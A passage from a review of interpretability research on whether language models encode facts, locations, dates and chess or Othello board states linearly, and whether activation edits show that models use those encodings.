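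They measure the effect with Spearman's rank correlation between $\alpha$ and the answer, which is 1 if the answer never moves the wrong way. For Llama-2-13B, the correlation averages 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The regression predicts elevation worst, yet elevation is among the easiest attributes to edit, while longitude is predicted well but is harder to edit. So, at least across these attributes, a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model's answer depends on the direction the probe finds.

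The weak result for longitude matters most for the idea of a map. The result may be weak partly because longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, so no straight direction can represent "further east" everywhere. The figures also need some caution, because the same paper reports a mean correlation of 0.85 ± 0.07 across attributes for the same model, which is hard to reconcile with 0.55 for longitude unless the two calculations differ.

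### Side effects on other attributes

An edit to the birth year also changes other answers. In Llama-2-13B, the correlation between this edit and the stated year of death is 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since someone born a century later should also die later, but the side effects extend well beyond related attributes like these. The table compares the average correlation for the attribute each edit targeted with the average for all the others.

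| Model | Intended attribute | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In Llama-2-7B, an edit affects other attributes nearly as consistently as the intended one. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that this model uses a shared direction for small and large numbers, which it converts into years or populations depending on the question. They suspect that Llama-2-13B also has directions specific to each attribute.

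The regression does about equally well on both models (R² is 0.90 and 0.91 for birth year), but the edits work much better on the larger one. This is one of the few hints that size changes how a model uses an encoding as well as how accurately a probe can read it, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If an edit moved the birth year by a century and the death year by two years, both could have a correlation of 1. The side effects might therefore be small in practice, and so might the intended effects. But directions fitted to the wrong attribute still push answers fairly consistently up or down, so a high correlation for the right attribute is only partial evidence of an encoding specific to it.

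### One linear map for each relation

Most facts about an entity aren't numbers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model's own computation from a subject to an answer is close to linear. Theirs is the method that Merullo and colleagues later used to study training data, and its linear map comes from a standard approximation. If $F(s)$ is the final activation as a function of the subject's activation $s$, then near a particular subject $s_i$

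$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i),$$

where the matrix $J_i$ contains the derivatives of $F$ at $s_i$. Averaging over eight example subjects gives one map for the whole relation:

$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \bigl(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\bigr).$$

The constant $\beta$ corrects for a bias in $W$, which underestimates how much the output changes between two real subjects because derivatives describe small changes. In the four relations where Hernandez and colleagues measured this, the output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as $W$ predicted. They set $\beta$ to 2.25 for GPT-J, the model they studied most closely.

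A map is faithful for a subject if it produces the same first token as the full model. Of the 47 relations in the dataset, 48% had a map that was faithful for more than 60% of subjects. Many of these relations concern grammar, common sense or stereotypes, such as the comparative form of an adjective or the gender the model associates with an occupation. Only seven of the 26 factual relations passed the 60% threshold in GPT-J.

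The edit runs the map backwards. To replace the model's answer $o$ with another answer $o'$, the researchers add

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

to the subject's activation. Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of $W$, because a full inverse would amplify noise. The edit succeeds if the first token of the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. The table shows some of the factual relations.

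| Relation in GPT-J | Map gives the model's answer | Edit gives the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 76% | 94% |
| Landmark to continent | 56% | 91% |
| President to birth year | 54% | 84% |
| City to country | 44% | 89% |
| Landmark to country | 36% | 68% |
| Person to mother | 14% | 39% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% |
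| Company to CEO | 6% | 31% |

Edits often succeed even when the map describes the model poorly. They work about as well as replacing $s$ with the activation of a real subject that has the desired answer, which is the most one could expect. These figures are favourable, however, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and number of directions that made the edits work best for each relation.

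The birth-year result is weaker evidence of a usable timeline than Popper's gradually changing birth year. The dataset has only 19 presidents, and GPT-J recalled the birth years of 11. The 19 presidents have 15 different birth years, which begin with just nine different tokens, so an edit can count as a success without producing the right year.

The landmarks are more informative. Country information could explain most of a location probe's accuracy, yet the linear map reproduces GPT-J's answer for a landmark's country only 36% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the map is estimated from eight examples rather than the tens of thousands used for the probe. Still, it shows that a fact can be easy to read linearly even if the model's own computation from the name to the answer is not linear.

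### Why some relations fit better

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the worst results have people or companies as answers. They suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the fit on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and found the same contrast, with 87.5% agreement for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They then tried to predict from the subject alone which relations would have a good map.

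For this they used the neutral prompt "X is known for". They averaged the model's derivatives over several entities of the same type, such as other countries, and applied the result to the activation for X to rank all tokens by how strongly that activation promotes them. If the model's answer to a question about X ranks high, the fact is prominent in the activation even though the prompt doesn't ask about it. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with how faithful the linear map was.

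A good linear map seems to depend largely on whether the model tends to mention the fact when it writes about the entity. OLMo-3-7B mentioned the right country 96% of the time when it wrote freely about a city, but the right father only 11% of the time when it wrote about a person. This fits the finding of Merullo and colleagues that edits work better for pairs that often appear together in training text. It also suggests that results for famous entities, the only kind Heinzerling and Inui tested, may not hold for obscure ones.

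Rohweder and colleagues also found a flaw that affects the older results. For 54 of the 91 people in the dataset, the model's answer about their university begins with the token "University", which a map can match without identifying the university. The university relation is one of the seven factual relations that passed 60% in GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues tested only how well the maps fit, not whether edits based on them work in newer models.

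### Neurons for dates and places

Gurnee and Tegmark used a different method to look for evidence that the model uses what probes find. They searched Llama-2 for individual neurons aligned with their probes. An MLP neuron multiplies the activation by a set of input weights and, depending on the result, adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream. A neuron responds to the information a latitude probe reads if its input weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and helps write that information to the residual stream if its output weights do.

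Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that respond to location or date across all the types of entity in the datasets. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They call this very strong evidence that the model has learned and uses these features, since nobody trained the neurons on coordinates or dates. They chose the neurons by comparing them with a probe trained on such labels, but it would be surprising for a neuron to track dates this well by accident.

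To test what the layer-19 neuron does, they gave Llama-2-7B prompts stating that a work "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the digit for the decade. They set the neuron to the same value on every token, then repeated this with different values. Changing the value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried (a famous song, a film and a book). For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons in the layer.

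The experiment used only three prompts. The edit also fixed the neuron's value at the token "19", so it may have directly affected the choice of digit instead of changing the date encoded at the work's name. The result shows that editing a time-related neuron can shift a date, but not that the model normally uses that neuron to recall dates.

Gurnee and Tegmark also ran the model on Wikipedia articles while setting two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time. For each neuron, they list the ten contexts where this hurt the model's predictions most. For one space neuron, most of these contexts describe a place's climate, and the model got worse at predicting codes such as "Aw", which stands for a tropical savanna climate. In the worst case, the loss rose by 2.1, meaning the correct token's probability fell to about an eighth of what it had been. For the other space neuron,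 many of the contexts are phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word should be "Europe".

The contexts for the layer-19 time neuron are more mixed. Two of the ten require a digit in a year, but most require part of a name, usually the title of a song or an album. Perhaps the neuron helps the model choose among works from the right period. These lists contain only the most extreme cases, and Gurnee and Tegmark give no averages, so the neurons could matter a lot in a few contexts and hardly at all in most others.

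### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) fitted probes for latitude and longitude to GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). They then adjusted a city's activation step by step to change the location the probes predicted from it, much as Li and colleagues had done with discs in Othello-GPT.

In their first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to identify a city's country from the model's last layer. The classifier became more accurate when they moved the encoded location in an earlier layer closer to the city's true location, and less accurate when they moved it farther away. Random changes had no effect, which suggests that later layers carry this particular direction forward. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China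 fell, but not by enough to change which country it chose.

The researchers added this classifier themselves, so the experiment shows that the information reaches the last layer, but not that the model uses it. The second experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions when completing sentences saying that a city "is located in the country of". The table shows how these predictions changed after 80 steps in each direction.

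| Change in | Towards the true location | Away from the true location |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.2 points | −49.6 points |
| Correct country among the top five | +0.4 points | −69.8 points |
| Score of the correct country before softmax | +0.01 | −9.25 |

The gains from better locations are statistically significant but too small to matter. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so improving the locations could barely help, while removing the spatial information seriously harmed performance.

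The large drop has another possible explanation. Suppose the probe is a matrix $T$, its target is $y$, and its error on activation $h$ is $r = Th - y$. With squared error, which is one of the two measures they used, and steps of size $\eta$, each step changes the error to

$$r' = (I \mp 2\eta\, TT^\top)\, r,$$

with the minus sign for steps towards the truth and the plus sign for steps away from it. If a step changes the error by 5%, then 80 steps towards the truth leave 1.7% of it, while 80 steps away multiply it by about 50. Edits towards the truth soon run out of room, but edits away from it can push the activation far outside its normal range.

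A change that large, in any direction, might ruin the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues tested random changes on their country classifier, but report no such test on GPT-Neo's own predictions. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the encoded location. A fairer test would move Tokyo's encoded location a limited distance and check whether GPT-Neo completes the sentence with "Argentina".

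### Graded answers and new legal moves

These experiments are good evidence that models use at least some of what the probes find. Damaging the activation wouldn't be enough to steer Popper's birth year in both directions or to make GPT-J name a chosen capital. The evidence is much weaker for coordinates. Edits to longitude had the least consistent effect of the attributes above, and edits to Tokyo's location didn't change the country.

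None of the effects is as strong as those of the board edits in Othello-GPT, where the model had to compute a new set of legal moves from a single changed disc. When researchers edit a stored fact, they change an attribute and then ask the model for that same attribute, as Tehenan and colleagues did with relation words.

Longer answers don't solve this problem. After Hernandez and colleagues edited an activation in GPT-J, the model wrote that Google had created Siri and went on to mention Google Maps. But once "Google" was in the text, the model could have continued this way without using the edited activation again.

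Numeric edits are also less precise. Heinzerling and Inui can make the model give a later birth year, but they can't choose a specific year, such as 1957, in advance, and edits of the same strength may have different effects for different people. They suspect that moving along one straight direction is too simple. An alternative might be to replace one value's activation with another's, as in the edits to character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But those counts come from the text itself, so the same method might not work for a stored birth year.

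Barenholtz leaves causal findings out of his comparison with static vectors, but even a successful edit does not show whether a model has a map or only word associations, because the model could use either. If a direction means roughly "words typical of the mid-twentieth century", adding it to Popper's activation could also make the model give a later birth year.

An edit would be stronger evidence that a model uses an attribute's representation if it changed answers to questions that don't ask for that attribute. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether the model uses two people's positions along the birth-year direction to answer "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" If it does, moving Popper's encoded birth year to 1860 should reverse the answer, but moving it to 1890 should not, because Einstein was born in 1879.

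## Game positions written in text, and the format in which they are encoded

Board games allow a stricter test than birth years because the moves fully determine the position, but the list of moves never states it. Web text contains many recorded chess games, so learning to track where the pieces stand could help a web-trained model predict that text. A model that does this could encode the board as game-trained models do, or in a way that reflects how people write about chess.

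### Moves and positions as text

People usually record chess games in Portable Game Notation (PGN). A game that begins with three moves looks like this:

`1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`

In "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", White moves a pawn to the square e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight (N) to f3. Pawn moves have no piece letter, and a number comes before each of White's moves.

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes a single position instead. After the same three moves, it reads:

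`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The slashes separate the eight rows of the board, which are listed starting from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares, so `5N2` means five empty squares, a white knight and two more empty squares. The remaining fields show that Black is to move, both players may still castle on either side, no en passant pawn capture is available, one move has passed since the last capture or pawn move, and the game is at move 2.

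Converting the first notation to the second requires working out information that PGN omits. For example, "Nf3" doesn't show that the knight came from g1, which is now empty. Some researchers use a third notation, UCI, which gives both squares but not the piece, as in `g1f3`. A reader can tell whether almost any square is occupied by checking whether it last appeared as a destination or a starting point, but has to trace the piece back through earlier moves to identify it.

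Most chess moves change only two squares, while an Othello move can flip discs across the board. A chess model therefore has less to update at each move, but it must track twelve kinds of piece.

### Chess models trained only on games

A suitable notation lets researchers test a model's knowledge of the board without fitting a probe. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 games in UCI notation. For 15% of the moves, chosen at random, they added a letter for the type of piece. After training, they could append N, for knight, to an unannotated game and check whether the model's next token was a square with a knight that could move.

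The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games the model had not seen. The model gave a correct square every time for the type of piece that the player actually moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other types. With only 15,000 training games, these figures fell to 91% and 89%.

These accuracies cover only some of the pieces on the board. The letter N always refers to a knight of the player about to move, so the test never includes the opponent's pieces. It also leaves out pawns and any piece that has no legal move. A model could answer perfectly whether it encoded pieces as White's and Black's or as "mine" and "theirs".

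In another test, Toshniwal and colleagues gave the model the starting square of a move and asked for the destination. Its answer was legal 97.7% of the time. When they restricted the model's attention to the latest 50 tokens, this fell to 95.8%, and for a model trained on 50,000 games it fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. The current board contains nearly everything needed to find a legal move, so a model that carried an up-to-date board forward should lose little accuracy when it can no longer attend to early moves. These models seem to rely partly on attending to those moves.

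Karvonen (2024) used linear probes in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, which makes it a closer comparison with Othello-GPT. He trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models read PGN one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character. For each square, a probe then chose among 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six piece types for either player.

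| Model | Legal moves | Squares correct, trained model | Squares correct, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.6% | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 99.8% | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The probe on the 16-layer model closes $(99.6 - 74.7)/(100 - 74.7)$, or 98%, of the gap between the random network's score and 100%. Unmoved pieces don't explain the result either. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that leaving out empty squares and pieces still in their initial positions lowers the F1 score of a linear probe on a chess model only from 0.99 to 0.98.

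The Othello model trained on championship games represented the board much less accurately than the one trained on random games. Karvonen suspected that the championship dataset was too small, and his results support this, since his own dataset has about 120 times as many human games. A model can evidently learn to represent the board accurately from games between people, which are the most common kind on the web.

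### What the chess probes show about colour

The accuracy of Karvonen's probes does not by itself show whether the model uses a player-relative encoding. He labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", but fitted separate probes to positions with White to move and positions with Black to move. Within each set of positions, "mine" always means the same colour, so white/black labels would have given the same result. Distinguishing the two encodings requires fitting a single probe to both kinds of position.

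*Measuring Progress* provides better evidence, reporting that linear probes in earlier chess work succeeded with mine/yours labels but not with white/black ones. But its own measurements use the model's activation at every period in the PGN text, partly because the board is not well defined in the middle of a move such as "Nf3". Periods come only before White's moves, so "mine" always means White at these tokens, and the choice of labels again makes no difference.

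In Karvonen's 8-layer model, the probes identified the mover's pieces slightly better than the opponent's for all six piece types. For pawns, the F1 scores were 0.997 for the mover and 0.980 for the opponent. This difference is weak evidence that the model's representation of the board depends on whose turn it is, since there would otherwise be no obvious reason for it.

### Removing a piece from the encoded board

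To test whether the model uses its internal representation of the board, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. For the 16-layer model, the subtraction raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%.

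The model does seem to use the edited board, but less reliably than Othello-GPT does. Of all sampled moves, 14.6% were illegal on the original board and 8.0% were illegal on the edited one, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited board. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving to the square the deleted pawn had occupied. Most moves by other pieces are legal whether or not the deleted piece is there, so the edit could have worked by making the model less likely to move that piece, without making it treat the square as empty. In that case, however, nearly all its moves should also have been legal on the original board. The edit also made other pawns less distinct.

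Less is known about how the model computes its representation of the board. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm by which a similar transformer, trained on PGN, does this.

### Othello after language pretraining

One way to study web-trained models is to train them further on a game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven types of model on Othello, each with and without pretraining on language. The table shows how often each model's top-ranked move was illegal. Each cell gives the error rate without pretraining, then the rate with it.

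| Model | 20,000 random games | 200,000 random games | All championship games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.8% / 32.4% | 13.6% / 19.9% | 5.6% / 13.6% |
| BART | 31.7% / 35.8% | 14.2% / 24.4% | 4.7% / 13.7% |
| T5 | 28.7% / 36.9% | 15.7% / 32.6% | 4.3% / 3.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 23.7% / 25.4% | 21.2% / 45.0% | 3.6% / 3.7% |
| Llama-2 | 35.4% / 41.5% | 16.9% / 33.4% | 5.7% / 7.0% |
| Mistral | 34.4% / 30.6% | 17.7% / 18.2% | 4.2% / 3.3% |
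| Qwen2.5 | 37.8% / 39.3% | 20.1% / 23.4% | 5.5% / 6.0% |

Pretraining mostly made the models worse at learning Othello. The pretrained version had the higher error in 38 of 49 comparisons, excluding those on the full set of more than 20 million random games, where every error rate was below 0.1%. Mistral was the exception and did better with pretraining in five of its seven comparisons. Some of the differences are probably noise. For example, the error of pretrained Flan-T5 rose from 25.4% to 45.0% with ten times as many training games.

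For Llama-2 and Mistral, Yuan and Søgaard trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and left the rest fixed. In the versions without pretraining, those fixed weights would be random, and it is unclear how this affects the results. The models also used a vocabulary of 60 moves, so any text about Othello in their pretraining data could not have helped much. The results show whether language pretraining helps a model learn a new game, not whether a web-trained model tracks a game that appears in ordinary text.

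Yuan and Søgaard found that larger models made fewer errors, but they compared sizes only for models without pretraining, on 20,000 games. Toshniwal and colleagues found that larger models can do worse when data are scarce. With 15,000 chess games, their largest model named a legal destination 67.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for their smallest. With 200,000 games, the largest was slightly better, at 98.2% compared with 97.7%.

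Yuan and Søgaard did not read individual squares from the activations. They took the final-layer activations of two models for the same moves, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and looked for a linear map between them:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \|WF_1 - F_2\|.$$

They then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations of one model and those of the other. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across seven pairs of models. They interpret this as evidence that the models learn similar features of the board, and consider it stronger support for an Othello world model than the earlier probes.

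That claim is hard to accept, because two models can have very similar activations while both represent the board poorly. Let $z$ be some information that both models encode, such as which squares players have used and how many moves have passed. If the models' activations are $F_1 = Az$ and $F_2 = Bz$, a suitable map can align them even if $z$ contains no disc colours. The best-aligned pair, BART and Mistral, reached 97.2% on random games after training on 20,000 games without pretraining. According to the table, these models' top-ranked moves were illegal about a third of the time.

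The paper also shows that the vectors closest to a predicted move's vector often belong to neighbouring squares. This is good evidence that the models learn some of the board's geometry, but co-occurrence could also produce this pattern, because each new Othello disc has to go next to an existing one.

Another of their results is evidence against the models keeping a fully reliable board. When models trained on all the random games had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the models kept an accurate board and updated it after their first move, the second should have been about as easy as the first, and the error rate should have stayed below roughly 0.2%.

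### Asking a model to write out the board

Researchers can test web-trained models without further training by giving them a game in PGN and asking for the final position in FEN. Cooper's *PGN2FEN* benchmark (2025) tests pretrained language models this way. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) describes the benchmark as requiring the exact final board.

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o 10,000 Lichess games, cut off after between 5 and 50 moves. They did not simply count wrong squares, because a board without one of its kings still has more than 98% of its squares right but makes no sense as a chess position. Instead, they played random legal moves from the board $\tilde S$ that GPT-4o had written and checked whether the same moves were legal from the true board $S$:

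$$p_m = \Pr(m \text{ random legal moves from } \tilde S \text{ are also legal from } S).$$

With $m = 4$, the average score fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50. If each move had the same chance $p$ of being legal, the score would be $p^4$, which gives $p = 0.88$ after 5 moves and $p = 0.35$ after 50. The boards for long games were therefore bad, but less bad than a score of 0.015 suggests. Harang and colleagues also report that the probability of a legal next move remains near one, which is hard to reconcile with this decline unless most errors affect only later moves.

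They argue that successful reconstruction is strong evidence of an internal world model, whereas failure doesn't prove that the model lost track of the state. They are right about failure, but success is weaker evidence than they claim. A model writes FEN a few characters at a time, so it could work out from the list of moves what is on e4 when it reaches e4, then do the same for f4, without any activation containing the whole board. Models answering questions about boxes seem to gather facts on demand in a similar way. A model that reasons in writing could also write down the board after every move and copy the last one. A correct FEN shows that the model can compute the position, but not that it had already done so when it finished reading the moves.

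A model can give wrong output even when its internal board is correct. It may track the pieces correctly but miscount the empty squares when writing FEN. When tested on moves instead, it may play badly because it is imitating a weak player. Karvonen found that his models estimate the players' skill from their moves. When games began with 20 random moves, the 16-layer model's win rate against a weak setting of the Stockfish chess engine fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding a direction for high skill to the model's activations raised the win rate to 43.2%. The model still had much of its ability, but it had been predicting how poor players would continue.

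The wording of the prompt also affects how often models give legal moves. *Generalization or Memorization* (Ethan Tang, 2026) gave models the position, so they didn't have to track it, and asked for the best move. RedPajama-3B, a web-trained model, gave a legal move 19.3% of the time. When the prompt also stated the number of moves to checkmate, this fell to 3.1%. The same addition raised the figure for OpenLLaMA-3B from 5.5% to 20.0%. Illegal moves are common even when the board is in the prompt, so an illegal move is weak evidence that a model has failed to track the board. *LLM Chess* (2025) can't test tracking either, because models can use a tool to see the current board.

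Legal or even excellent moves can be misleading too. Tang trained a 25-million-parameter model only on positions paired with their best moves. It found the best move in 84.6% of puzzle positions, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on chess text. But its success depended heavily on training with similar positions. A version trained on about 55,000 positions from chess engine games, instead of 13 million puzzles, gave a legal move in only 28.3% of puzzle positions.

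Walker and Lyons found a milder version of this problem in networks that they trained to output the full position after every move. At the largest size, about 40 million parameters, four kinds of network got every detail right in at least 99.95% of positions from human games. For random legal games of the same length, the figure was between 96.6% and 99.0%. For longer random games, it was only about 80% for the best networks. These networks were trained on the correct boards, so their accuracy doesn't show what a model would learn by predicting text. But the results do show that testing only on human games can hide errors, and this would apply to a probe as much as to written output.

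### The missing board probe

The most direct test would be to fit a linear board probe to a general-purpose model that has not been fine-tuned on games, using PGN as input. A limited search found no such study, so this section lacks a comparison with Othello-GPT and Karvonen's models.

Indirect evidence on whether web-trained models track a chessboard is mixed. These models do not seem to update the contents of a box when a text moves an object, which suggests that they may not update a chessboard either. But the text after `2.Nf3` is very often another legal move, whereas a story about boxes can continue in many ways that have nothing to do with their contents. Some models are also trained on many chess games. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a 2024 blog post, Karvonen notes that GPT-4's training data included a collection of PGN games by players rated above 1800. Keeping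 at least part of the board up to date would help a model trained this way predict the next move.

### White and Black, or mine and theirs

Even if a web-trained model represents the full board, it may not encode the pieces relative to the player about to move. In Othello, swapping the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. In chess, one also has to flip the board, because White's pawns move up it and Black's move down. For example, the player to move can advance a pawn from e4 to e5 as White, but to e3 as Black. A chess model therefore can't ignore colour as fully as an Othello model can, though it could still store ownership and turn separately.

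Representing colour directly is more useful for a model trained on web text. Commentators write that White has a strong bishop or that Black should resign. The result `1-0` means that White won, whoever moved last. FEN writes a white knight as a capital N, whoever is to move. A model trained to predict moves, commentary and printed positions might therefore use an absolute encoding, a relative one or both.

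A linear probe can distinguish these possibilities. As with Othello discs, let $c$ be a piece's colour (+1 for White, −1 for Black) and $m$ its ownership (+1 for the player to move, −1 for the opponent). With White to move, $m = c$, and with Black to move, $m = -c$, so a linear probe can't compute ownership from colour and the turn, or colour from ownership and the turn. The table shows the probe results expected under each encoding.

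| What the activation contains | One probe for colour | One probe for ownership | Colour probe fitted with White to move, tested with Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and turn | Fails | Works | Gives the opposite colour |
| Colour and turn | Works | Fails | Works |
| Colour and ownership | Works | Works | Close to guessing |
| No running board | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The third row needs some explanation. When the probe sees only positions with White to move, colour and ownership are identical, so it has no reason to prefer either. If both are equally strong in the activation, the penalty on large weights splits the prediction evenly:

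$$\hat c = \tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}m.$$

This gives the right answer when White is to move, but when Black is to move, $m = -c$ and the two halves cancel. This transfer test would therefore reveal a double encoding that ordinary accuracy scores would miss. Karvonen's game-trained models would be good ones to try it on first.

A probe marked "Fails" in the table may still score above 50%. White's pieces start on one side of the board and Black's on the other, so a probe can often predict a piece's colour from its square, especially early in the game. The right baseline is a predictor that always chooses the most likely state of each square at that point in the game. This baseline would probably do much better in the opening than later on.

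The encoding might also change with the surrounding text. A model could label pieces as "mine" and "theirs" in a bare list of moves, but as "White" and "Black" when a commentator discusses the same game. One could test this by fitting a probe on bare PGN and applying it to the same positions with commentary between the moves. Neither the commentary nor a FEN in the prompt should give the locations of the pieces, because the probe might then only recover information stated in the text.

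If a model encodes both the ownership and the colour of a piece, it may use them for different purposes. Editing the ownership of a knight on f3 should then change which moves the model predicts, but not whether it writes the knight as a capital letter when asked for the FEN. Editing the knight's colour should change the capitalisation but not the predicted moves.
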